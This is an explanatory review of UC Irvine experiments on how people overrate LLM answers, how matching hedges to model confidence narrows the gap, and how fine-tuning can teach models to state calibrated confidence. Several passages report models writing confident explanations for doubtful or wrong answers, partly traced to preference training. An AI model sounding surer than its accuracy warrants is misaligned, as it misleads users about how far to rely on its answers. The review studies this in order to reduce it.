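# Uncertainty language and trust in AI answers: the experiments of Padhraic Smyth, Mark Steyvers and colleagues

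## The gap between what a model knows and what its users believe

People overestimate the accuracy of answers from large language models (LLMs) and can barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones. A model's own output probabilities distinguish right from wrong answers considerably better than people do. Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and six co-authors at the University of California, Irvine, measured this gap in online experiments and found that it shrank when the wording of the answers matched the model's confidence.

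The experiments compare model confidence with human confidence. Model confidence is the probability that the model's answer is correct, computed from its output probabilities. Human confidence is a person's estimate of that probability, based only on what the model wrote. LLM products do not usually display the probabilities, so users must rely on the text. *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented example in which the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance at 0.95.

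"There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers said when UC Irvine (2025) announced the results. Here "know" refers only to how closely the model's probabilities follow its actual accuracy, and the experiments do not depend on whether a model has beliefs.

### The team and the paper

Smyth, a computer scientist, and Steyvers, a cognitive scientist, have met to talk about their projects since the early 2000s. "We speak different languages, but we're both interested in intelligence," Smyth told UC Irvine. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded two of their joint proposals on how people and AI work together.

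Their earlier work combined human and machine judgments about images. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) merged a person's label for a picture with a classifier's probabilities. On one image set, the people erred 4.62% of the time, the classifiers 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) added the person's confidence rating to the calculation. Both papers used a formula to combine the judgments, based on the machine's probabilities. Someone reading an LLM's answer has to combine it with their own judgment unaided, without seeing those probabilities.

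Steyvers is the lead author of the LLM paper. The team first released it as a preprint in January 2024, with two models, 240 participants and only multiple-choice questions. They had also tried two versions of Meta's Llama 2 but found the explanations too poor to use. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version online in January 2025, with a third model, a set of short-answer questions and 301 participants across the two main experiments. Another 81 people took part in a supplementary experiment. All the participants in the main experiments were native English speakers living in the United States, and the median age of those who gave their details was 34.

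### How the team read out model confidence

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it computes a probability for each candidate before it picks the next. The team used this directly for multiple-choice questions. They gave the model a question with four options and ended the prompt in such a way that the next token should be one of the letters A to D. Then they took the log-probability of each letter and rescaled the four values so that they summed to one:

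$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of letter $k$. The most likely letter is taken as the model's answer, and its probability is the model confidence. This confidence is at least 0.25 because it is the largest of four probabilities that add up to one.

Short-answer questions have no fixed list of options, so the team used the p(true) method, which Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The model first writes an answer. In a separate prompt, the team then asks the model whether that answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the model confidence.

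*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) later found a weakness in this method. Models gave inflated confidence to answers, and were worse calibrated, when the answers appeared as their own responses rather than in the user's message. This happened with p(true) as well as with other methods. The Irvine team's short-answer scores could contain some of that inflation, but not enough to make the model overconfident, because its confidence on those questions was somewhat below its accuracy.

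The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 of them, 35 from each of ten topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team ran in its smaller version gpt-4o-mini, answered 336 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. (The university's announcement wrongly gives MMLU as the source of all the questions.)

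The team did not draw the questions at random. They wanted questions spread about evenly over the range of model confidence, from near-guesses to near-certainty, and this put more low-confidence questions into the sample than the full sets contain. Models are less accurate on such questions, so the samples were harder:

| Model | Accuracy on the larger set | Accuracy on the questions sampled |
|---|---|---|
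| GPT-3.5 | 63% (all of MMLU) | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 51% (all of MMLU) | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 85% (5,000 TriviaQA questions) | 63% |

### Two ways for confidence to be wrong

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The team measured it with expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into $M$ confidence bins of equal width, took the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

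$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. A lower ECE means better calibration. Suppose that 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60 are right. The ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of zero, or 0.1.

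ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy as an absolute value, so an ECE of 0.1 can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. The team therefore also reported an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. ECE also does not measure how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its sampled questions right, so a reader who put 55% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero without identifying a single mistake.

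Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Its measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which } a > b}{R \times W}$$

$R$ is the number of correct answers and $W$ the number of incorrect ones, so there are $R \times W$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Within a pair, $a$ is the confidence in the correct answer and $b$ the confidence in the incorrect one. A tie counts as one half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The reader who always answers "55%" scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

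AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the 99% would badly mislead anyone who took it at face value. If half the responses were wrong, the ECE would be close to 0.5.

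They also point out that measures such as AUC depend on how hard the task is for whoever performs it. Two models that judge their own answers equally well may therefore have different AUCs because one is better at the task. This matters for comparisons between GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, but less for comparing a model with its readers, because both sets of confidence scores concern the same model's answers to the same pool of questions.

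The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between human confidence and model confidence, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in discrimination.

### Experiment 1: default explanations

In the first experiment, the participants read default explanations, which a model writes when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. The team told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Forty-one people judged GPT-3.5, 39 judged PaLM 2 and 42 judged GPT-4o, with 40 questions each.

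Participants saw each question with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the model was right. In the multiple-choice version, they then chose an answer themselves, using the explanation and their own knowledge. The team dropped this second step for the short-answer questions to avoid tempting people to look up the answers.

One of GPT-3.5's explanations shows how hard it could be for participants to spot a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 had to pick which of four chemical compounds had the wrong name. It picked "iron(III) nitrate" and argued that the correct name was iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate. The option already had that name, so the argument contradicted its choice. But the explanation discussed Roman numerals and oxidation states without expressing any doubt, and a reader who has forgotten their chemistry could easily take it for a competent answer.

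The results were as follows, with the model's score before the participants' score in each cell:

| Model and questions | ECE (lower is better) | Overconfidence error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | .104 / .264 | .064 / .220 | .751 / .589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | .154 / .291 | .098 / .229 | .746 / .602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | .141 / .165 | .008 / .084 | .781 / .593 |

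On the multiple-choice questions, participants greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Their average confidence was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for PaLM 2, but the models correctly answered only 55% and 50% of the questions in the pool. Expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so this overestimate accounts for most of the participants' calibration error.

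Some of the overestimate is probably due to the choice of questions. People who formed their expectations from everyday use of an LLM would have expected higher accuracy than the models achieved on these harder samples. If readers had given GPT-3.5 the same average rating on the whole of MMLU, they would have overrated it by 14 percentage points instead of 22. For PaLM 2 the change would be only one point, because its sample was hardly harder than the full set. The short-answer result is the most vulnerable to this problem, because GPT-4o's accuracy was 22 points lower on the sample than on the larger set. It also had the smallest calibration gap, at .024. The overestimate in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how far people overrate LLMs in daily life.

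The discrimination gap is more robust than the calibration gap. General optimism cannot explain it, because participants' AUCs would have been the same if they had all lowered every rating by the same amount. The sampling did not inflate the models' AUCs either. On the larger sets they were .78, .73 and .85, about the same as on the samples or higher. Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while a typical participant's rating was higher for it about 59% of the time. With GPT-4o, participants came close to the model on calibration but fell further behind it on discrimination than with either of the other two models.

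The team computed AUC for each participant and averaged the results, but they pooled all participants' ratings to compute ECE because each person had rated too few answers for a reliable individual score. Pooling can hide individual errors, since one person's overconfidence may cancel another's underconfidence within a bin.

A low human AUC has at least two possible causes. The default explanations may contain few signs of which answers are likely to be wrong, or readers may not know enough to spot them. A chemist, for example, would not believe the iron nitrate explanation. Steyvers and colleagues expected most participants to lack expertise in the subjects, and noted that crowd workers without special training had scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research, compared with 25% for guessing.

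The team also checked whether people who considered themselves knowledgeable were better judges. At the end, participants estimated how well they would score on each topic. Median estimates for the ten MMLU topics ranged from 30% for subjects such as high-school physics to 45% for subjects such as high-school world history. For each topic, the team then compared participants who estimated above 50% with those who estimated below. For GPT-3.5, the self-rated experts had an AUC of .600 against .579 for the others, and an ECE of .289 against .292. The team found no statistical support for a real difference in AUC, and no effect of expertise in the PaLM 2 experiments either.

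This result is about how knowledgeable people believed they were. The team did not recruit physicists to judge physics answers, for example, and specialists might do better.

### The age of the models

The three models date from 2022 to 2024, so scores such as an ECE of .104 or an AUC of .781 don't describe current LLMs. Google retired text-bison, the PaLM 2 model in the experiments, in April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *model versions* page. OpenAI set a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for the GPT-3.5 version that the team used, according to its *Deprecations* page, and plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027.

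Newer models answer far more questions correctly, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that they were not always better calibrated than older ones. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated either. *ConfidenceBench* used the confidence that models state when asked, not their output probabilities, so its scores are not directly comparable with the Irvine team's. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that the models it tested were still overconfident on average. Neither study measured how much confidence readers place in the answers.

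## What changed when the wording matched the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations and measured how much this changed people's confidence. They used the same models and pools of questions as in the first experiment but new participants, of whom 60 judged GPT-3.5, 60 judged PaLM 2 and 59 judged GPT-4o.

### Experiment 2: three levels of confidence, three lengths

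The team had each model write about its answers at three levels of confidence: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Each level came in three lengths: a long explanation, a short one in as few words as possible, and the uncertainty phrase alone. According to the preprint, GPT-3.5's long explanations averaged 770 characters and its short ones 227, while PaLM 2's averaged 441 and 123.

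In one question, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a 0.5 kg cart at rest and sticks to it, and the task is to choose what the carts then have in common: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. GPT-3.5 correctly chose option A, velocity. The shortest version of the text was only "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or its less certain equivalent. The long "sure" explanation added that the carts stick together and so have the same final velocity. The long "not sure" explanation first said that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together, but still ended with A as the most likely answer.

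The team balanced the wording across questions without regard to model confidence, so an answer that was close to a guess could appear with "I am sure". Each participant saw a question only once, in one version. This let the team separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the question. UC Irvine described the wording in this experiment as "linked to the LLM's internal confidence", but the team introduced that link later, in the analysis, and participants did not see it.

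Participants were more confident in answers worded "somewhat sure" than in those worded "not sure", and more confident still in those worded "sure". The Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none, was above 100. The team counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. In the preprint's version of the experiment, participants' average confidence in "not sure" answers was 52% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, compared with 77% and 75% for the default explanations in Experiment 1.

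People also agreed somewhat on how much weight to give an answer's wording and length. The team averaged each participant's ratings for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then correlated these averages between pairs of participants. The mean correlation was about .55 for both sets of multiple-choice questions and .34 for the short-answer questions.

### Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot errors

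Participants placed more confidence in longer explanations, but were no better with them at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with the bare phrase. Both scores are close to chance, partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence and so added noise to the ratings.

The preprint, which had 40 participants per model and no bare phrases, found weaker evidence that length matters. Length made no difference for GPT-3.5, and for PaLM 2 it raised confidence only for the "not sure" explanations. Some of the effect in the final version may therefore come from having an explanation at all rather than from its length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation also made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

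Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in a subject may be especially susceptible to surface features such as the length of an answer or the absence of hedges. Length may not affect judgment in a simple way, though. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge GPT-5's reasoning on 15 critical-thinking problems, seven of them with a planted error in the conclusion. They estimated that people had a 25% chance of judging a faulty response correctly when it was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. With only seven faulty responses across the three lengths, these differences may reflect the particular problems more than length.

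### The matching rule

To find out what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence, the team used a rule with two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For an answer with model confidence $p$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

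The thresholds were .65 and .75 for GPT-3.5, .50 and .70 for PaLM 2, and .50 and .60 for GPT-4o.

After the experiment, the team applied this rule to the ratings they had already collected, keeping those where the wording happened to match the rule and discarding the rest. For example, if GPT-3.5's confidence in an answer was .40, they kept the ratings from people who had seen it with "I am not sure" and dropped those from people who had seen "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Because the three wordings appeared equally often, about a third of the ratings should remain. For GPT-3.5, that is roughly 800 of 2,400, or 13 of each participant's 40.

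No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The results are a simulation of one, built from real ratings.

### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers four questions, two correctly and two incorrectly, and the GPT-3.5 thresholds determine the wording:

| Question | Model confidence | Answer | Rating of default explanation | Matched wording | Rating of matched explanation |
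|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | right | .85 | "sure" | .85 |
| 2 | .70 | right | .80 | "somewhat sure" | .65 |
| 3 | .60 | wrong | .90 | "not sure" | .40 |
| 4 | .30 | wrong | .75 | "not sure" | .40 |

With the default explanations, the reader's average rating is .825, although only half the answers are right. The right answer has the higher rating in two of the four possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUC is .5. With the matched explanations, the average rating falls to .575, much closer to the accuracy of .50. Both right answers now have higher ratings than both wrong ones, so the AUC is 1.

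The reader doesn't need to know the subject to get this improvement, only to give lower ratings to less certain wording. But the model must generally be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose the model had a confidence of .95 in its wrong answer to question 3. The explanation would say "I am sure", the reader would rate the answer .85, the same as the answer to question 1, and the AUC would drop to .625.

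### The results

In the real data, matching improved both measures for all three models. The share of the gap closed is the improvement divided by the original difference between the participants' score and the model's:

| Model | Human ECE, default to matched | Model's ECE | Share of gap closed | Human AUC, default to matched | Model's AUC | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .264 to .150 | .104 | 71% | .589 to .694 | .751 | 65% |
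| PaLM 2 | .291 to .225 | .154 | 48% | .602 to .652 | .746 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | .165 to .111 | .141 | all | .593 to .689 | .781 | 51% |

For GPT-4o, the participants' calibration error (ECE) fell below the model's own. This is possible because GPT-4o's confidence was too low on these questions, and readers do not have to copy a model's errors. But the participants' ratings were still inaccurate. The hedges reduced their overconfidence error from .084 to .008, so most of the remaining ECE of .111 probably came from ratings that were too low.

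The AUCs stayed below the models' own in every case. One likely reason is that three phrases carry less information than a probability. GPT-3.5's answers with confidences of .30 and .60 both get the phrase "I am not sure", so a reader who goes only by the phrase cannot rank one above the other.

### Hedges or reasons

The prompts for Experiment 2 changed more than the opening phrase. For the "not sure" versions, the team told the model to explain why it was not sure of its answer, so the text often contained reasons for doubt as well as a hedge. GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation for the cart question even ended by giving D as the correct answer, although it was supposed to explain the choice of A.

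GPT-3.5 got the question about the wrongly named chemical compound wrong, and the "not sure" version in the preprint gave readers a good reason to doubt its answer. It included the fact that iron(III) nitrate was a correct name for the compound, which shows that the answer was wrong. A reader could lower their rating because of that fact and ignore the hedge. The bare phrases avoid this problem because they contain no reasons, but the team pooled all three lengths when they applied the matching rule.

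A supplementary study, Experiment 3, comes closer to isolating the effect of hedging. The team had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each rewrite its own default explanations as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. For the cart question, the "not sure" rewrite kept the physics almost word for word and added phrases such as "I am not entirely sure, but I believe". Forty people judged GPT-3.5's rewrites and 41 judged PaLM 2's.

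After matching, the ECE was .158 for GPT-3.5 and .195 for PaLM 2, and the AUCs were .678 and .689. All four scores were better than with the default explanations. GPT-3.5's scores were slightly worse than in Experiment 2, and PaLM 2's were better. Hedging therefore seems able to produce most of the improvement without new reasons for doubt. The experiment doesn't perfectly separate wording from content, because a model can also change the content when it rewrites a text.

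### People's own answers did not improve

In the multiple-choice experiments, the uncertainty language made no real difference to the accuracy of participants' own answers. Their accuracy was 51% in Experiment 1 and 52% in Experiment 2 for GPT-3.5, and 45% and 47% for PaLM 2.

The team's explanation is that most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. Data in the preprint support this. Across its three experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 32% of cases, whereas the model's answer would have been right in 45%.

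The task also limited how much a warning could help, because participants had to pick one of four options on the spot. A low-confidence answer is still the model's best guess. If GPT-3.5 answers A with a probability of .40, none of the other three options has a higher one, so someone who knows nothing about the subject does best to stay with A, however uncertain the wording. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision.

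Better judgments about the model and better answers are therefore separate outcomes, and the experiments found evidence only for better judgments.

### From the simulation to a working system

The team chose the thresholds using the same ratings they used to calculate the reported results. They tried a grid of values and kept the pair with the best combination of ECE and AUC, giving ECE a third of the weight of AUC. This procedure favors thresholds that fit chance patterns in one sample, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than the same thresholds would produce with new questions and people.

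As a check, the team calculated results for every pair of thresholds on the grid. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC was .649 and the average ECE was .203. Both are better than the default scores, but they close only 37% of the discrimination gap and 38% of the calibration gap, compared with 65% and 71% for the tuned thresholds. The evidence for a better AUC was at least moderate (a Bayes factor above 3) in 52% of the settings. The averages include rules that nobody would adopt, such as thresholds of .25 and .30, which would attach "I am sure" to nearly every answer. A sensible rule chosen in advance would probably score between the average and the tuned result.

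The results for the rewritten explanations in Experiment 3 depended more on the choice of settings. In the preprint, Steyvers and colleagues found at least moderate evidence of a better AUC in only 17% of the settings. They put this down to the rewritten wording's smaller effect on people's confidence.

Comparing the preprint with the final paper suggests that the gain in discrimination is more dependable than the size of the gain in calibration. In the preprint's version of Experiment 2, the best thresholds were .55 and .65 for GPT-3.5 and .80 and .85 for PaLM 2, whereas PaLM 2's thresholds in the final paper were .50 and .70. The AUCs hardly changed between the two versions (.692 and .694 for GPT-3.5, .655 and .652 for PaLM 2). Calibration changed much more. PaLM 2's matched ECE was .134 in the preprint, which was better than the model's own, and .225 in the final paper. The final version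 also had more participants and included the bare phrases, so the thresholds may not be the only cause of the changes.

Nobody took part in both experiments, so differences between the two groups of participants could account for some of the change between default and matched explanations, in either direction. They cannot account for the effect of the wording itself, because each participant in Experiment 2 saw all three levels of confidence. If less certain wording lowers people's ratings, and the model uses it mostly for answers that are more likely to be wrong, people should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

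By discarding the mismatched ratings, the team also assumed that participants would have given the remaining ratings in a fully matched system. This assumption is harder to check. The participants had read "I am sure" in front of many doubtful answers and "I am not sure" in front of many good ones, and anyone who noticed may have stopped paying much attention to the phrases. In a matched system the phrases would be more reliable, so people might give them more weight, including when the model is confidently wrong. The simulation could therefore understate or overstate the effect of matched wording in real use.

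All the questions had short factual answers that were either right or wrong. With easier questions, most matched explanations would begin with "I am sure", and readers would see fewer warnings. A long answer may contain a dozen claims of varying reliability, and readers cannot tell from a single phrase at the start which of them to doubt.

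## Whether models can be trained to state their confidence accurately

The matching rule takes two prompts, one for the answer and its probability and another for the explanation. In the published paper on these experiments, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call this a limitation and suggest looking for a one-step method.

The rule also needs output probabilities, which developers don't always provide. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the researchers could not get usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. Probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", C is very likely to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful. A model that could state its confidence with its answer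 would avoid these problems.

### Why explanations sound surer than the model is

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why default explanations sound confident even when the model's probabilities are low. One is that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and developers train the model to write the kind that people prefer. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the model may learn to be more convincing than its answers deserve.

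The other hypothesis is that the model commits to an answer before justifying it. An LLM chooses each token to fit the text so far, so if that text already contains an answer, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it. The team compares this to people's tendency to overrate an option once they have chosen it. Their procedure may have encouraged the effect, because they gave the model its own answer and asked for an explanation. The experiments tested neither hypothesis, and both could be true.

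Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence that preference training plays a part. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt asked for such expressions, most models used confident phrases more often than hedges, and 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong.

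To find the source of this, they compared models at different stages of training. Models without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while models with RLHF did the opposite. They also tested a reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters during RLHF. For questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

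In four sets of human preference data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore penalized hedging but did not reward expressions of certainty. Penalizing hedges is enough to make a model sound sure, because readers relied on plain statements about as much as on openly confident ones.

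The differences in the human data are small. Hedged answers were also wrong more often than confident ones in the MMLU test, so raters may have rejected some hedged responses because of their errors. This problem affects the reward model's scores less, because the model scored different phrases for the same simple questions.

### Evidence of an internal signal

A model can learn to state its confidence only if it has some internal signal on which to base the statement. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found such a signal. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the models' confidence. They then repeated the questions but allowed the models to decline to answer. The less confident a model had been on a question the first time, the more likely it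 was to decline it.

To test whether confidence caused this behavior, they computed the average difference between Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered other questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often.

The models also rated their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the output probabilities did, but they helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Gemma's internal activity contained more information about confidence than either measure captured, so training could improve what a model reports.

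### Fine-tuning a model to state a number

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tried such training on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They released the study in October 2025 and have since revised it. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens.
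2. Find the most frequent answer and calculate the agreement $s$, the share of the ten answers that match it.
3. Take all the questions with the same agreement and calculate $a(s)$, the share of them for which the most frequent answer is correct.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most frequent answer, right or wrong, followed by a confidence score based on $a(s)$.

The target score for each question is

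$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, when eight of ten answers agree on a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the most frequent answer might be right only 35% of the time. The model then learns to state a confidence of about .35, not .80. The random number had no measurable effect on calibration or discrimination, but it made the scores more varied. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values with it and 12 without it.

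The repeated sampling is needed only for training. Afterwards the model gives an answer and a confidence score in one pass, and nobody needs to see its output probabilities.

The team trained the models on MMLU-Pro, on GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems) and on TriviaQA. They tested them on new questions from these sets and on three unfamiliar ones: MetaMedQA for medicine, LegalBench for law, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were as follows:

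| Test questions | Training questions | ECE, before to after | AUC, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | .61 to .05 | .52 to .68 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | .75 to .04 | .53 to .76 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | .41 to .08 | .75 to .83 |
| MetaMedQA | all three sets | .23 to .18 | .71 to .75 |
| LegalBench | all three sets | .33 to .20 | .58 to .63 |
| TruthfulQA | all three sets | .10 to .18 | .67 to .73 |

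Before training, the model mostly stated confidences such as .85, .90 or .95, whether it was right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

The drop in calibration error on GSM8K looks larger than it would be on a typical set of math problems. The team left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed, so the remaining questions were harder. An overconfident model can have an ECE of .75 only if it gets no more than a quarter of the questions right. On the full set, the error before training would probably have been much smaller.

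Accuracy hardly changed, because the model had learned to repeat its own most frequent answers rather than the correct ones. The higher AUCs therefore reflect better confidence scores, not better answers.

The gains were smaller in medicine and law, and calibration on TruthfulQA became worse even though discrimination improved. This may be because the model learned its scores from hard MMLU-Pro questions, often with ten options, whereas TruthfulQA questions have only two. The same level of agreement can correspond to much higher accuracy on easier questions, where a score that was right for MMLU-Pro would be too low. Anyone using this method in a new field would need to check the scores against known answers from that field.

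### Rating one answer and comparing two

The team also trained the models on a different task, picking which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If both tasks drew on the same internal estimate of confidence, training on one should improve performance on the other.

Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare its confidence across questions made it better at those comparisons but did not improve its confidence scores for single answers. Training on single answers did not make it better at comparisons either. The team concludes that the model learned a separate routine for each task.

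Training on both tasks together worked better. On the unfamiliar sets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC for single answers rose to .79 in medicine, .66 in law and .76 on TruthfulQA, and its ECE fell to .15, .15 and .13. All six scores were better than with training on single answers alone, although the ECE on TruthfulQA was still above its original .10. Llama's confidence scores also improved with the combined training, but it was slightly worse at comparisons than after training on comparisons alone. With only two models, it is hard to know which pattern is more typical.

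### Matching the model or matching the facts

A model's stated confidence can be called accurate if it matches the model's internal state, which researchers call faithful calibration, or if it matches how often the model is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, a faithful statement would express complete certainty, but it would mislead a reader who trusted it.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of the third step of their method, the accuracy step, by leaving it out, so that GPT-4.1-mini learned to state its raw agreement with itself. On MMLU-Pro, the expected calibration error (ECE) was .31 without the step and .05 with it. On GSM8K, it was .37 without the step and .04 with it. The model's agreement with itself was much higher than its accuracy, so without the step it learned to overstate its confidence.

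Discrimination was about the same either way. As long as accuracy rises with agreement, the accuracy step changes the scores but not their order. Raw agreement is therefore enough to rank answers by reliability, and questions with known answers are needed only to turn that ranking into usable probabilities.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, studied faithful calibration in words, with 16 models and ten sets of questions. They split each response into $N$ claims and calculated

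$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|$$

Here $d_n$ is another LLM's rating of how decisive the wording of claim $n$ sounds, and $c_n$ is the share of 20 further responses that support the claim. If 40% of them support it, a flat assertion ($d_n = 1$) scores .4, while a hedged version with a decisiveness of .5 scores .9.

The researchers averaged the results so that every level of internal confidence counted equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of about .5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between .36 and .54, so most scored about the same as a model that never hedges, or lower. Simple instructions to do so raised the averages to between .50 and .62.

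Methods designed to match confidence to the facts sometimes made the wording less faithful. Two of them reduced GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on one set of trivia questions from .57 to .13 and .21. Improving one kind of calibration therefore does not guarantee that the other will improve.

Liu and colleagues got better results by having an LLM write system prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61% without any training, and human judges preferred these responses 83% of the time. Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that preference training causes overconfident wording. When they asked the 8B version of Tulu 3, an open model, to express uncertainty, its faithfulness score rose slightly with each stage of training after the base model, from .52 to .53 to .55.

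*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey Steyvers co-wrote, still concludes that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, though it reports consistent improvements from prompts of this kind and from reinforcement learning that rewards accurate self-assessment.

### From numbers to words

The fine-tuning study tested numerical confidence rather than hedging words and had no human readers, so it does not establish that the trained models would help people judge answers. A developer could apply the matching rule to the stated number to choose a hedge, or train the model to write the hedges itself. In either case, each hedge would have to be used for the level of confidence that readers take it to express.

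In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues, including Smyth and Steyvers, tested how models interpret such words. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 expressions, from "almost certain" down to "very unlikely". Individuals differed, but as a group they ranked the expressions consistently.

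The team then gave ten LLMs the same task. Seven of them, including GPT-4 and the 70B version of Llama 3, assigned probabilities much as people did. But when the sentences were about facts the models could have learned about in training, such as the capital of Peru, the models' estimates of the speaker's confidence depended on whether the statement was true. People showed this bias too, but much less strongly.

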